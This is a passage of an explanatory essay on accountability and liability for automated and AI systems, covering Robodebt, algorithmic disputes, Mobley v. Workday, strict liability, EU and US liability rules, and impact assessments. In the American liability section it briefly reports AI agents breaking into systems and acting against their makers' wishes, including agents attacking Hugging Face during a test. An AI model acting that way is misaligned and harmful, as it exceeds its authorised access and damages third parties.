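Other bodies that might have intervened did little better. Ministers dismissed a social media campaign, #NotMyDebt, and parliamentary committees lacked the expert advice to find the legal flaw. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, named four bodies as ineffective checks, including the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal, in a passage quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The tribunal was a forum in Bovens's sense for each person who appealed, but no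 forum that had seen the problem could impose consequences on the scheme as a whole.

### What ended Robodebt and what people got back

In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases in the Federal Court. After the first woman sued, the department reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. The second woman, Deanna Amato, also claimed interest on a tax refund that the government had taken, which helped her case continue. The government eventually conceded, and on November 27, 2019, the court declared that her debt had no lawful basis. The department stopped relying on averages alone that month, and the scheme formally ended in mid-2020. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, written by a later Australian government, attributes the scheme's end to the court's finding and rejects former ministers'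 claim that they stopped the scheme once they learned of the problems.

According to Carney, the scheme had raised unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 put the amount it had actually collected at about A$751 million. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Class members appealed because they thought this was too little, and on June 23, 2026, almost ten years after some of the demands were made, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. Shared equally among the 526,000 people, that would be about A$900 each.

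The Robodebt refunds and cancellations reached hundreds of thousands of people who had never appealed, whereas a tribunal win had helped only the person who brought the case. But the court ended Robodebt because it was unlawful. Carney doubts that, without a change of government, the old system would have stopped a lawful scheme that made equally bad mistakes. In Britain, for example, a flaw in how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, assigns wages to months makes some people's payments swing sharply. The government has refused to rebuild Universal Credit, arguing that this would cost too much.

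Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would supply what the people in debt had lacked: a clear path to review, a plain-language notice that a decision is automated, published rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and publication of important first-level tribunal decisions. Australia has since replaced the tribunal with one whose leaders can refer a recurring problem to the department. The department then has three months to report what it has done, but it doesn't have to fix the problem.

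An early test in 2024 went fairly well. A tribunal panel found that the department had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights, and the department paused recovery of similar debts reasonably quickly. But the revived Administrative Review Council declined to investigate when the tribunal referred the issue to it.

Secrecy remains a problem. The government refused to repeal the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information law, so it could again use that exemption to hide the details of a scheme. From December 10, 2026, a privacy rule will require organisations to disclose that they use certain kinds of automated decisions, but according to Carney, it will not require them to reveal how the decisions work.

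### How institutions respond when people object

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over algorithmic systems. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier studies and the press. From 87 candidates, they kept those in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable institution. They stopped adding cases when they were learning nothing new from them.

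The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators. The study includes regulators, even though they usually hold the power, because they sometimes can't enforce their decisions. European authorities, for example, have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, a total of €95.7 million. Clearview has largely avoided paying by arguing that it falls outside European jurisdiction.

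Institutions resisted in six main ways:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about fares, was a separate legal entity.
- They denied or played down the harm. An executive at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, which had given out weight-loss tips.
- They tried to block the challenge. Arkansas argued that people whose home care it had cut must finish its own appeals process before going to court.
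- They defended the system. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an algorithm that set school exam grades "robust".
- They kept it secret. Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret.
- They conceded a little or delayed. Amazon continued to monitor French warehouse workers in a disputed way while it appealed against a €32 million fine.

Several of these arguments failed. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer, and Arkansas lost in its supreme court. But the challengers had to spend time and money answering each one. Robodebt is not among the 43 cases, but the department's behaviour fits the pattern, since it gave way to individuals who appealed and continued the scheme for everyone else.

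Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affected the outcome. Challengers did better when they could trace a tangible harm to a particular institution and when they formed coalitions that attracted attention. The outcome also depended on whether the institution had an affordable alternative and whether anybody could enforce a decision against it. Framing the dispute well also helped. Lawyers in Idaho, blocked by the trade-secret claim, argued instead that the state had denied their clients a fair chance to contest the cuts. Teachers in Houston made a similar argument against a secret formula that rated their work, and the district agreed to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers who could not challenge them.

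People can win quickly when these factors align, as they did in the British exam dispute of 2020. An algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades. Students could see the harm on results day, everyone knew who was responsible, and the government already had teachers' grades to use instead. The government gave way within days. Google employees, by contrast, have protested since 2021 against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. The contract bars Google from withdrawing its services in response to a boycott, and the protests have not ended it.

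These factors are plausible, but Pi and colleagues, who call their study exploratory, derived them from the same 43 cases the factors are meant to explain. Researchers would have to test the factors on new disputes to find out how well they predict success.

### What challengers win and whether it lasts

The outcomes in the study fall into four groups: relief for individuals, changes to the system, changes to wider rules or practices, and little or nothing. According to the paper's coding of its 43 cases, the institution abandoned the system or the contested plan in 16, and individuals received money or had an earlier position restored in only seven. One of those seven is doubtful because the paper lists compensation in a wage dispute at McDonald's but describes the dispute as ongoing.

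Systems were stopped in 16 of the 43 cases, which is probably far above the usual rate. One of the two earlier studies from which the paper drew cases was about institutions that had dropped an algorithm, and well-publicised disputes are more likely to end with the institution publicly backing down. The comparison with individual relief is more informative, because it suggests that even fairly successful challengers often stop a system without getting anything for the people it has already harmed.

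Institutions sometimes change a system before they compensate anyone. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, while families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers were still pending. Arkansas at first did the opposite, giving back pay to people whose care it had cut but resisting an audit or withdrawal of the algorithm. Institutions can therefore use individual remedies to keep a system running, as Australian officials did when they cancelled debts one at a time.

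A formal win may also take years to have any effect. People in Idaho sued over the care-budget formula in 2012 and obtained a 2017 settlement requiring the state to replace it. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for still not replacing the formula and appointed an official to supervise the work, which was unfinished in 2026. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that police had evaded the ban, and voters that year let the police adopt new surveillance tools first and seek approval later.

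Thirteen of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began, but not all of them were successful. One was a hunger strike outside Anthropic that drew no reported response from the company.

### How often harm leads to a remedy

Xiao and colleagues counted reported AI incidents and found that companies rarely withdraw a product. They also sorted the responses by purpose, and an incident could fall into more than one category.

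| Purpose of the response | Share of 1,060 incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | public protest, statements by those responsible |
| Attribution | 47% | investigations, lawsuits |
| Remedy | 15% | fines, prosecutions, dismissals, compensation |
| Reform | 28% | redesign, removal of products or content, new laws or policies |

The 15% figure for remedy overstates what harmed people received, because it includes fines, which regulators keep. There were fines or other penalties in 114 incidents, but compensation in only 65, or 6% of all incidents. Compensation was sometimes very small, as when a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 over its search suggestions.

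The language model GPT-4 Turbo classified the incidents by extracting who had done what from each summary and the linked articles, then deciding which categories applied. On a sample of 200 incidents, it agreed with human coders 87% of the time about the action and 79% about who had taken it. That is good enough to show that statements are far more common than compensation, but counts of rare events are less reliable. If the model wrongly found compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 compensation cases would be mistakes. It could also have missed some real ones.

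The press reports behind the data would also miss most quiet refunds and confidential settlements. The data end in late 2024, when many lawsuits were unresolved. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, for instance, came in 2025. In some incidents nobody had asked for money, so the 6% is not the success rate of people who did. Still, someone who follows AI incidents in the news will rarely read that a victim was paid and will very often read a company's statement.

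### Appeals by one person or by many

A right of appeal is least useful to people who lack time, money or confidence. Carney draws on research into "administrative burden", which includes learning the rules, gathering papers, meeting deadlines and coping with the worry. All of this is harder for people who are ill, poor or not used to paperwork. In welfare, the government may already have cut the payments a person lives on. If most people with a good case give up, officials can cite the low number of appeals as evidence that the system works.

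People who challenge a system together can share the cost. One legal team can establish how a program works on behalf of everyone it affects, and many similar complaints may reveal a pattern that no single complainant could see. An institution also can't end the case by paying one person. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf, and EU countries may allow such organisations to act without that authorisation. In the United States, companies can make joint action harder through their terms of service. OpenAI, for example, uses its terms to try to send disputes over personal data to individual arbitration, a private process outside the courts.

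Collective challenges also have drawbacks. Lawyers and campaigners choose which complaints to pursue, and may settle for less than some members want, as the appeal against the first Robodebt settlement shows. A payment based on an average can be too small for a person who lost her home and too large for someone who worried for a week. The woman whose lender confused her with someone else might not benefit, because few other applicants share her problem. She needs her file corrected this month, and a class action won't do that.

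Individual appeals are therefore still necessary, but they protect other people only if somebody reads them together and can act on what they reveal. Australia's new tribunal can consider appeals together, though it still depends on enough people appealing. The royal commission also recommended a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness and usability. Such a body could have examined Robodebt's income averaging in its first month, before anyone had found the old payslips they needed to challenge a debt.

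## Who answers when many parties built the system

People who received letters demanding money under Robodebt at least knew the letters came from a government department. When a screening program harms a patient, the parties involved may include a university that collected images, a company that trained a model on them, a vendor that turned the model into a product and a hospital that used it. If the patient asks what went wrong, each can truthfully describe its own part and refer her to the others.

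### Nissenbaum's four barriers, then and now

One of Nissenbaum's examples in 1996 was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had reused software from an older machine. That software also had errors, but the older machine had hardware locks that kept them from hurting anyone. The Therac-25 relied on software instead. Programmers, hardware designers, managers and hospital staff all had some part in the overdoses. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, the person who made the key decision is often not the one who seems to have caused it.

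Cooper and colleagues think machine learning increases the number of people involved in building a system. Different teams may choose the problem, collect the data, pick a type of model, train many versions, select the best one and monitor it in use, often going back to repeat a step. A bias in the data can grow at later stages. Many teams also start from a general-purpose model trained by another company, such as Google's language model BERT, which itself had many makers. If that model does badly at a particular job, its developer can blame the team that chose it, and the team can blame the developer for not stating the model's limits.

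The second barrier is the "bug", which developers can use to excuse errors as unavoidable. Better tools have made this excuse harder to use for coding errors, but machine learning has made it easier again because some of its errors are unavoidable. Developers distrust a model that gets every test question right, since it probably fits its training data too closely. But the excuse can also cover bad decisions, such as assuming that a program can identify criminals from photographs of their faces.

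People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. With machine learning, they can also blame mathematics or chance. When ProPublica reported in 2016 that a program for predicting reoffending was biased against Black defendants, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and pointed to one that its program met. Changing only the order of the training images can noticeably alter how well a model detects tumours, and developers tend to attribute the difference to chance, although somebody still chose which version to release. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can switch between excuses. If a patient won't accept that her wrong result was within the program's stated error rate, the developer can call it a bug, and if she rejects that too, go back to the error rate.

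Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong rights over their products while using licences and terms of service to disclaim responsibility for them. They now also claim ownership of the data that passes through their servers, and cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Some blame the user, as Tesla has after accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature.

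These barriers can weaken. Many computer scientists came to expect developers to correct discrimination by their models, though they could have treated it as an unavoidable result of biased data. Cooper and colleagues hope the field will also come to expect developers to correct privacy violations and manipulation.

### One missed diagnosis and four careful organisations

The hospital's screening program, which is right for 94% of its 10,000 patients, could have come about like this:

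- A university published a set of eye images. Its datasheet warned that few of them came from people over 80.
- A developer used them to train a general model for medical images. Its model card gave accurate test results and advised buyers to run their own tests before using the model on patients.
- A vendor adapted the model for eye screening, tested it at three clinics and guaranteed 94% accuracy overall.
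- The hospital checked the results after a year and found that the guarantee had held.

The hospital also used the program in care homes, where many residents have cataracts that blur the images. The program got 150 of the roughly 500 care-home patients wrong (30%), and 450 of the other 9,500 (under 5%). The total was still 600 errors in 10,000 patients. One of the 150 care-home patients it got wrong was an 84-year-old woman who lost sight that prompt treatment would have saved.

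Each of the four organisations can show that it met its own standard, but none of those standards required anyone to test the finished program on care-home residents.

Cooper and colleagues point out that even when a standard of care exists, people in a long chain may not know to whom they owe that care. The university did not know that its images would end up in an eye-screening product, let alone one for care homes. They add that it can be unclear who deserves an answer after harm occurs. The woman lost her sight, but all 500 residents faced the higher risk, including the 350 who got a correct result.

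A court could still find somebody at fault, most likely the hospital, which decided to use the program in care homes and could have looked at those results separately. The vendor could also be liable if it knew that its customers screened very old people. When several defendants are at fault for the same injury, many legal systems let the claimant collect all of her compensation from any one of them and leave them to argue over their shares. Cooper and colleagues themselves call tracing these harms an "addressable technical challenge". But the claimant would have to pay lawyers and experts to find the fault in records that belong to four organisations.

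They propose, among other things, an audit at every stage of development. But in this example, every stage would pass its own audit. Somebody would have to test the assembled system on the people it is used on, and of the four parties, only the hospital knows who those people are.

### Blaming the chatbot and blaming the driver

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

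In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

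The tribunal did not need to know who had built the chatbot. Moffatt had dealt with a single company, had kept a screenshot and could calculate his exact loss. The woman in the care home never dealt with the vendor or the developer, and she has no screenshot of the program's assessment of her eye. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though its reasoning is hard to fault.

If blaming the software fails, the blame may fall on the person who worked most closely with it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the human operator of an automated system can take the blame and so protect the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

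In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Federal investigators concluded that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was distracted by her phone, and criticised Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

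The safety driver was partly to blame, and Uber did settle with Herzberg's family. But the company had relied on one person to stay alert for hours while usually having nothing to do, which people are known to be bad at.

An essay on AIhub argues that Elish's idea overlooks that people who work alongside these systems also prevent most failures by correcting mistakes all day, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. If specialists reviewed the hospital's doubtful images, every error they caught would make the program look better, but a specialist who missed one would be the obvious person to sue.

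### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's share

An American case may settle how far a software vendor has to answer for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that every one rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

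Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that used its hiring software. Federal discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and the "agents" of employers, and Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the employment-agency theory but let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's tools do part of their traditional job, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Judge Rita Lin saw no reason to treat a task delegated to software differently from one delegated to a person.

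At the hearing, Judge Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be, and Lin wrote that agency liability exists to close this gap.

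Vendors are not liable for everything their customers do with a product. If an employer sorts a spreadsheet by date of birth and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that Lin applied this distinction in May 2025, when she let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. The group covers people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, but not those screened only on criteria the employer chose.

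The distinction is sensible, but an applicant can't tell which side of it she falls on. Workday's customers own the applicant data. In July 2026 the court found that Workday does not legally possess that data, even though it is on Workday's servers, because it is in customer accounts that Workday may not freely open. The evidence about who was scored, and how, is therefore spread across hundreds of employers that Mobley did not sue. The court also let Workday withhold its bias tests of one tool, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

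According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" that job applicants are challenging in court. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group, arguing that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also opposed wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. The applicants' own expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contained no ages.

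Workday adds that the applicants who gave statements reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway and a tool could noticeably lower older applicants' chances without changing what any one rejected applicant remembers.

The company has lost other arguments. In June 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday's conduct at its California headquarters, even when the applicant and the job are outside the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies the allegations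 and says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved that the tools discriminate. Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027 about whether the applicants can continue as a group. If they can't, most will probably drop out, because few people can afford to sue over one job they might not have got anyway.

### What strict liability would change

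Under strict liability, claimants could avoid much of the argument about who was careless. Cooper and colleagues recommend it for harms that many parties contributed to, because it moves the "bad luck" from the victims to whoever is best placed to prevent such harms.

In the screening program, one firm now runs the whole service and pays $1 million a year for specialists to review doubtful images, as the Hand formula required. The 200 errors that remain after review cost patients $2 million. The firm earns $2.5 million before paying for the review, and, to begin with, nobody else benefits from the service.

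| Millions of dollars a year | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earnings before the review | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost of the review | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Compensation the firm pays | 0 | −2.0 |
| **Firm's profit or loss** | **+1.5** | **−0.5** |
| Loss that patients bear | −2.0 | 0 |
| **Overall result** | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |

Under a negligence rule, the firm owes the 200 patients nothing because it took reasonable care, so it offers the service and makes $1.5 million. The service's total costs exceed its benefits by $0.5 million, but the patients bear the harm. Under strict liability, the firm would lose $0.5 million, so it would not offer the service.

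The firm would pay for the review under either rule. Under strict liability, skipping the review would cost the firm $6 million for 600 errors, instead of $3 million for the review and the 200 errors that remain. But only strict liability makes the firm consider the harm that remains despite careful conduct when it decides whether to operate and on what scale. The economist Steven Shavell worked this out in general terms in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

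Strict liability also gives the firm a reason to look for better precautions. A further check that removed the last 200 errors for $3 million would not be worth buying under either rule. But if the firm's engineers could cut the price to $1.5 million, the firm would save $500,000 a year under strict liability by using the check. Under negligence, the firm would be liable for not using it only if a patient discovered that the cheaper check was possible and convinced a court that the firm should have used it.

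The most serious objection is that other people usually do benefit. If patients gained $3 million a year from early treatment, beyond what they paid, the service would be worth $2.5 million overall, and strict liability could still drive it out of business. The firm could cover its loss by charging each of the 10,000 patients an extra $50, and in return they would get compensation for errors that cost them an average of $200 each. Most should accept that, but some could not afford the extra $50. The firm also can't easily charge those who benefit without being customers, such as a health service that saves money through screening. A public subsidy could keep such a service running, though someone would have to work out what the service was worth.

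A firm that pays an insurer a flat premium has less reason to prevent errors, because the insurer pays for them. The insurer can charge careful firms less, but it has little claims history for judging which firms are careful. Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Patients could instead rely on their own health insurance, which is usually cheaper to run than a liability system, but that would take away the firm's reason to be careful.

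A patient would also still have to prove causation, so someone whose disease was already beyond treatment would lose under either rule. But strict liability would help when many parties built the system, if the law named one party to pay. The woman in the care home could claim from the vendor without proving whether the data, the model or the hospital's use of it was to blame. The vendor could then recover money from its suppliers under contracts that it is much better placed to negotiate than she is. Strict liability would help less if the law named the wrong party, such as the university, which could hardly have prevented her injury and might stop publishing data if it had to pay.

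Strict liability compensates people without giving them an explanation. The firm could pay each injured patient, treat the $2 million as a running cost and never explain why the program failed in care homes. This is partly why Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from liability.

### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will apply a form of strict liability to software. It covers products that go on the market from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Free open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless.

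The directive lets an injured person claim against the manufacturer and against the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built in. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or, failing that, others in the supply chain. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. When more than one company is liable, each is liable for the whole amount, and none can use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

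The directive also helps claimants with evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Such rules would have been useful to Mobley, but the directive would not cover a claim like his. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not for discrimination or a lost job.

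The directive is less strict than the rule in the table because the claimant must prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. With the specialists' review, the screening service is right 98% of the time, and a court might well decide that nobody is entitled to expect more from a screening test. The 200 patients would then get nothing, as under negligence. An error rate of 30% among care-home residents looks much more like a defect, if the vendor could have foreseen that hospitals would use the program on them. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries may limit this defence.

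In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that still depend on fault, including those against companies that merely use an AI system. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Patients suing a hospital, or rejected customers suing a lender, therefore depend on the ordinary law of each country.

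### American liability bills

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but legal experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that act against their makers' wishes. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap.

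Some proposals would write a standard of care into federal law. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That would at least give the duty a forum, since an official could demand an account before anyone was hurt.

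Others focus on who can sue and who can be sued. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill under which both the developers and the operators of agents that hack would face criminal and civil liability (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). One example of a third party is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test it had no part in.

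The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, comes closest to the European approach. It would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product, including under strict liability. A deployer would be liable for misusing or modifying the system. A deployer that did neither could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This condition protects the claimant by keeping the deployer in the case when the developer has no money.

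None of these proposals is law. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation that includes company liability. President Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto.

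### When the company has no money left

Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after families sued it over the deaths of underage users, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company says the service will keep running.

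In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the case usually come first. People with injury claims generally share what is left with the other ordinary creditors, and a buyer can usually take over the business free of most old claims. If a company sold for $32 million, lenders and lawyers took $12 million, and the remaining claims came to $200 million, each remaining creditor would get ten cents on the dollar. Injured people would receive no more than that even if a court had found the company strictly liable for every claim.

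Several families sued both Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle a number of those cases. Having several parties behind a system can help a victim, as long as the law lets her recover from the ones with money.

The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive that strict liability should create. A start-up with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, whether its product might do $10 million of damage or $500 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to carry insurance before they release a risky product, as most countries do for drivers. The United States goes further with nuclear power. Each plant's operator must carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators must contribute. A similar arrangement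 for AI developers could pay victims even after the responsible company had closed, and would give its competitors a reason to care how it tested its models.

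## Impact assessments as a way to make developers answer

An insurance fund can pay people after a company has closed, but by then there may be nobody left to explain why the company thought its product was safe. In an impact assessment, which is a documented study of a system's likely effects, the developer or operator gives that explanation before anyone gets hurt. If the hospital had done one before it took its eye-screening program into care homes, it would have had to describe the residents. It might then have noticed that nobody had tested the program on patients with cataracts.

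Cooper and colleagues write that standards of care do not guarantee accountability, and that impact assessments "attempt to fill this gap". A standard describes sound work, but the rules for an assessment can also specify who must answer, to whom, when, and what happens if the answer is poor. They say only that this may correct harms.

Assessors can also look at harm that a system causes when it works as intended. A facial-recognition system that never makes a mistake would pass any accuracy standard, but people who know the police are using it may stay away from a protest.

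### Ten components

Emanuel Moss, one of the paper's four authors, had worked on the details a year earlier with Watkins and other colleagues. In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), they studied how impact assessments work in five other areas: the environment, city budgets, human rights, privacy and data protection.

One of their cases shows a complete assessment process. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, and the law required an environmental assessment first. Anadarko hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil and water and looked for rare species and archaeological remains. They compared the company's plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The bureau published the results, took public comments and granted the permit. Before it could drill, Anadarko had to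 justify the wells to an agency that could have refused.

The report, from the research institute Data & Society, divides such a process into ten components. Each supplies something that a standard of care lacks, but any of them can fail.

| Component | What it supplies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | A law or accepted norm that obliges the actor to answer | The law is vague, or nobody has the money to apply it |
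| Actor and forum | Who answers, and to whom | One organisation plays both parts, or the forum can't demand changes |
| Catalysing event | What triggers the duty to answer | Exemptions let developers avoid it |
| Time frame | When the actor must answer | It is too early to know the design or too late to change it |
| Public access | Material that outsiders can use to question the actor | Secrecy, or language that few people understand |
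| Public consultation | A chance for affected people to object | Officials listen and change nothing |
| Method | Evidence on which the forum can judge | Assessors fill in a checklist without studying real use |
| Assessors | Someone to gather the evidence | They depend on the client or can't see the system |
| Impacts | What the actor has to answer for | The chosen measures miss some of the harm |
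| Harms and redress | A route to repair | People can't report a harm that the assessors missed |

The forum, in the second row, matters most, because without it the other components only produce better information. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) warn in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that public consultation is no substitute for a forum.

### Assessments that nobody has to act on

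In 2018 Facebook was under pressure over its role in the violence in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. It hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effects on human rights there. The consultants visited the country, interviewed about 60 people and recommended changes, including a separate human rights policy. Facebook published their report, though no law required it to.

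Outside assessors carried out this assessment using a method, and the public could access it, but it involved no forum with any power over Facebook. Facebook had commissioned the study and decided which recommendations to follow. The assessment also came after the violence and gave the people who had fled no way to get compensation. The Data & Society report argues that voluntary audits and disclosures of this kind can have important effects but are not accountability, because the organisation answers only to itself.

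A law can leave similar gaps. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill that Congress did not pass, would have required large companies to assess their systems but let each company decide whether to publish the results. Under such a law, a job applicant might never learn that an employer's software vendor had found a bias in its program and sold it anyway.

Even a regulator that reads every assessment may not be enough. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that the regulator must also answer to the public, mainly through the courts. Otherwise, they expect regulators to gradually adopt the developers' view of an adequate assessment, much as judges came to accept employers' own procedures as signs of fair treatment.

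Outsiders can sometimes make developers answer without having formal powers. In April 2020 Germany's public health authority announced an app to trace contacts of people with Covid-19. European law required a data protection assessment for the app. An interest group published its own assessment, and scientists wrote a critical open letter. After the outcry, the authority changed how the app would handle data. The critics knew about the plan early enough to influence it, but people seldom have such early notice when a company buys hiring software.

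### How Canada scores a system

Since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to assess their own systems when software makes or helps to make an official decision about somebody, such as whether to grant a benefit. The senior official in charge of the programme must complete and publish the assessment before the system goes into use. Having one identifiable official is an improvement for people trying to find out who answers for an algorithm.

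The assessment is an online questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which the secretariat last updated in May 2026, officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If they earn at least 80% of the points for precautions, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, then determines the system's level. In the version of the directive in force in early 2024, the levels had these effects:

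| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The program may | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | The program may | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board |

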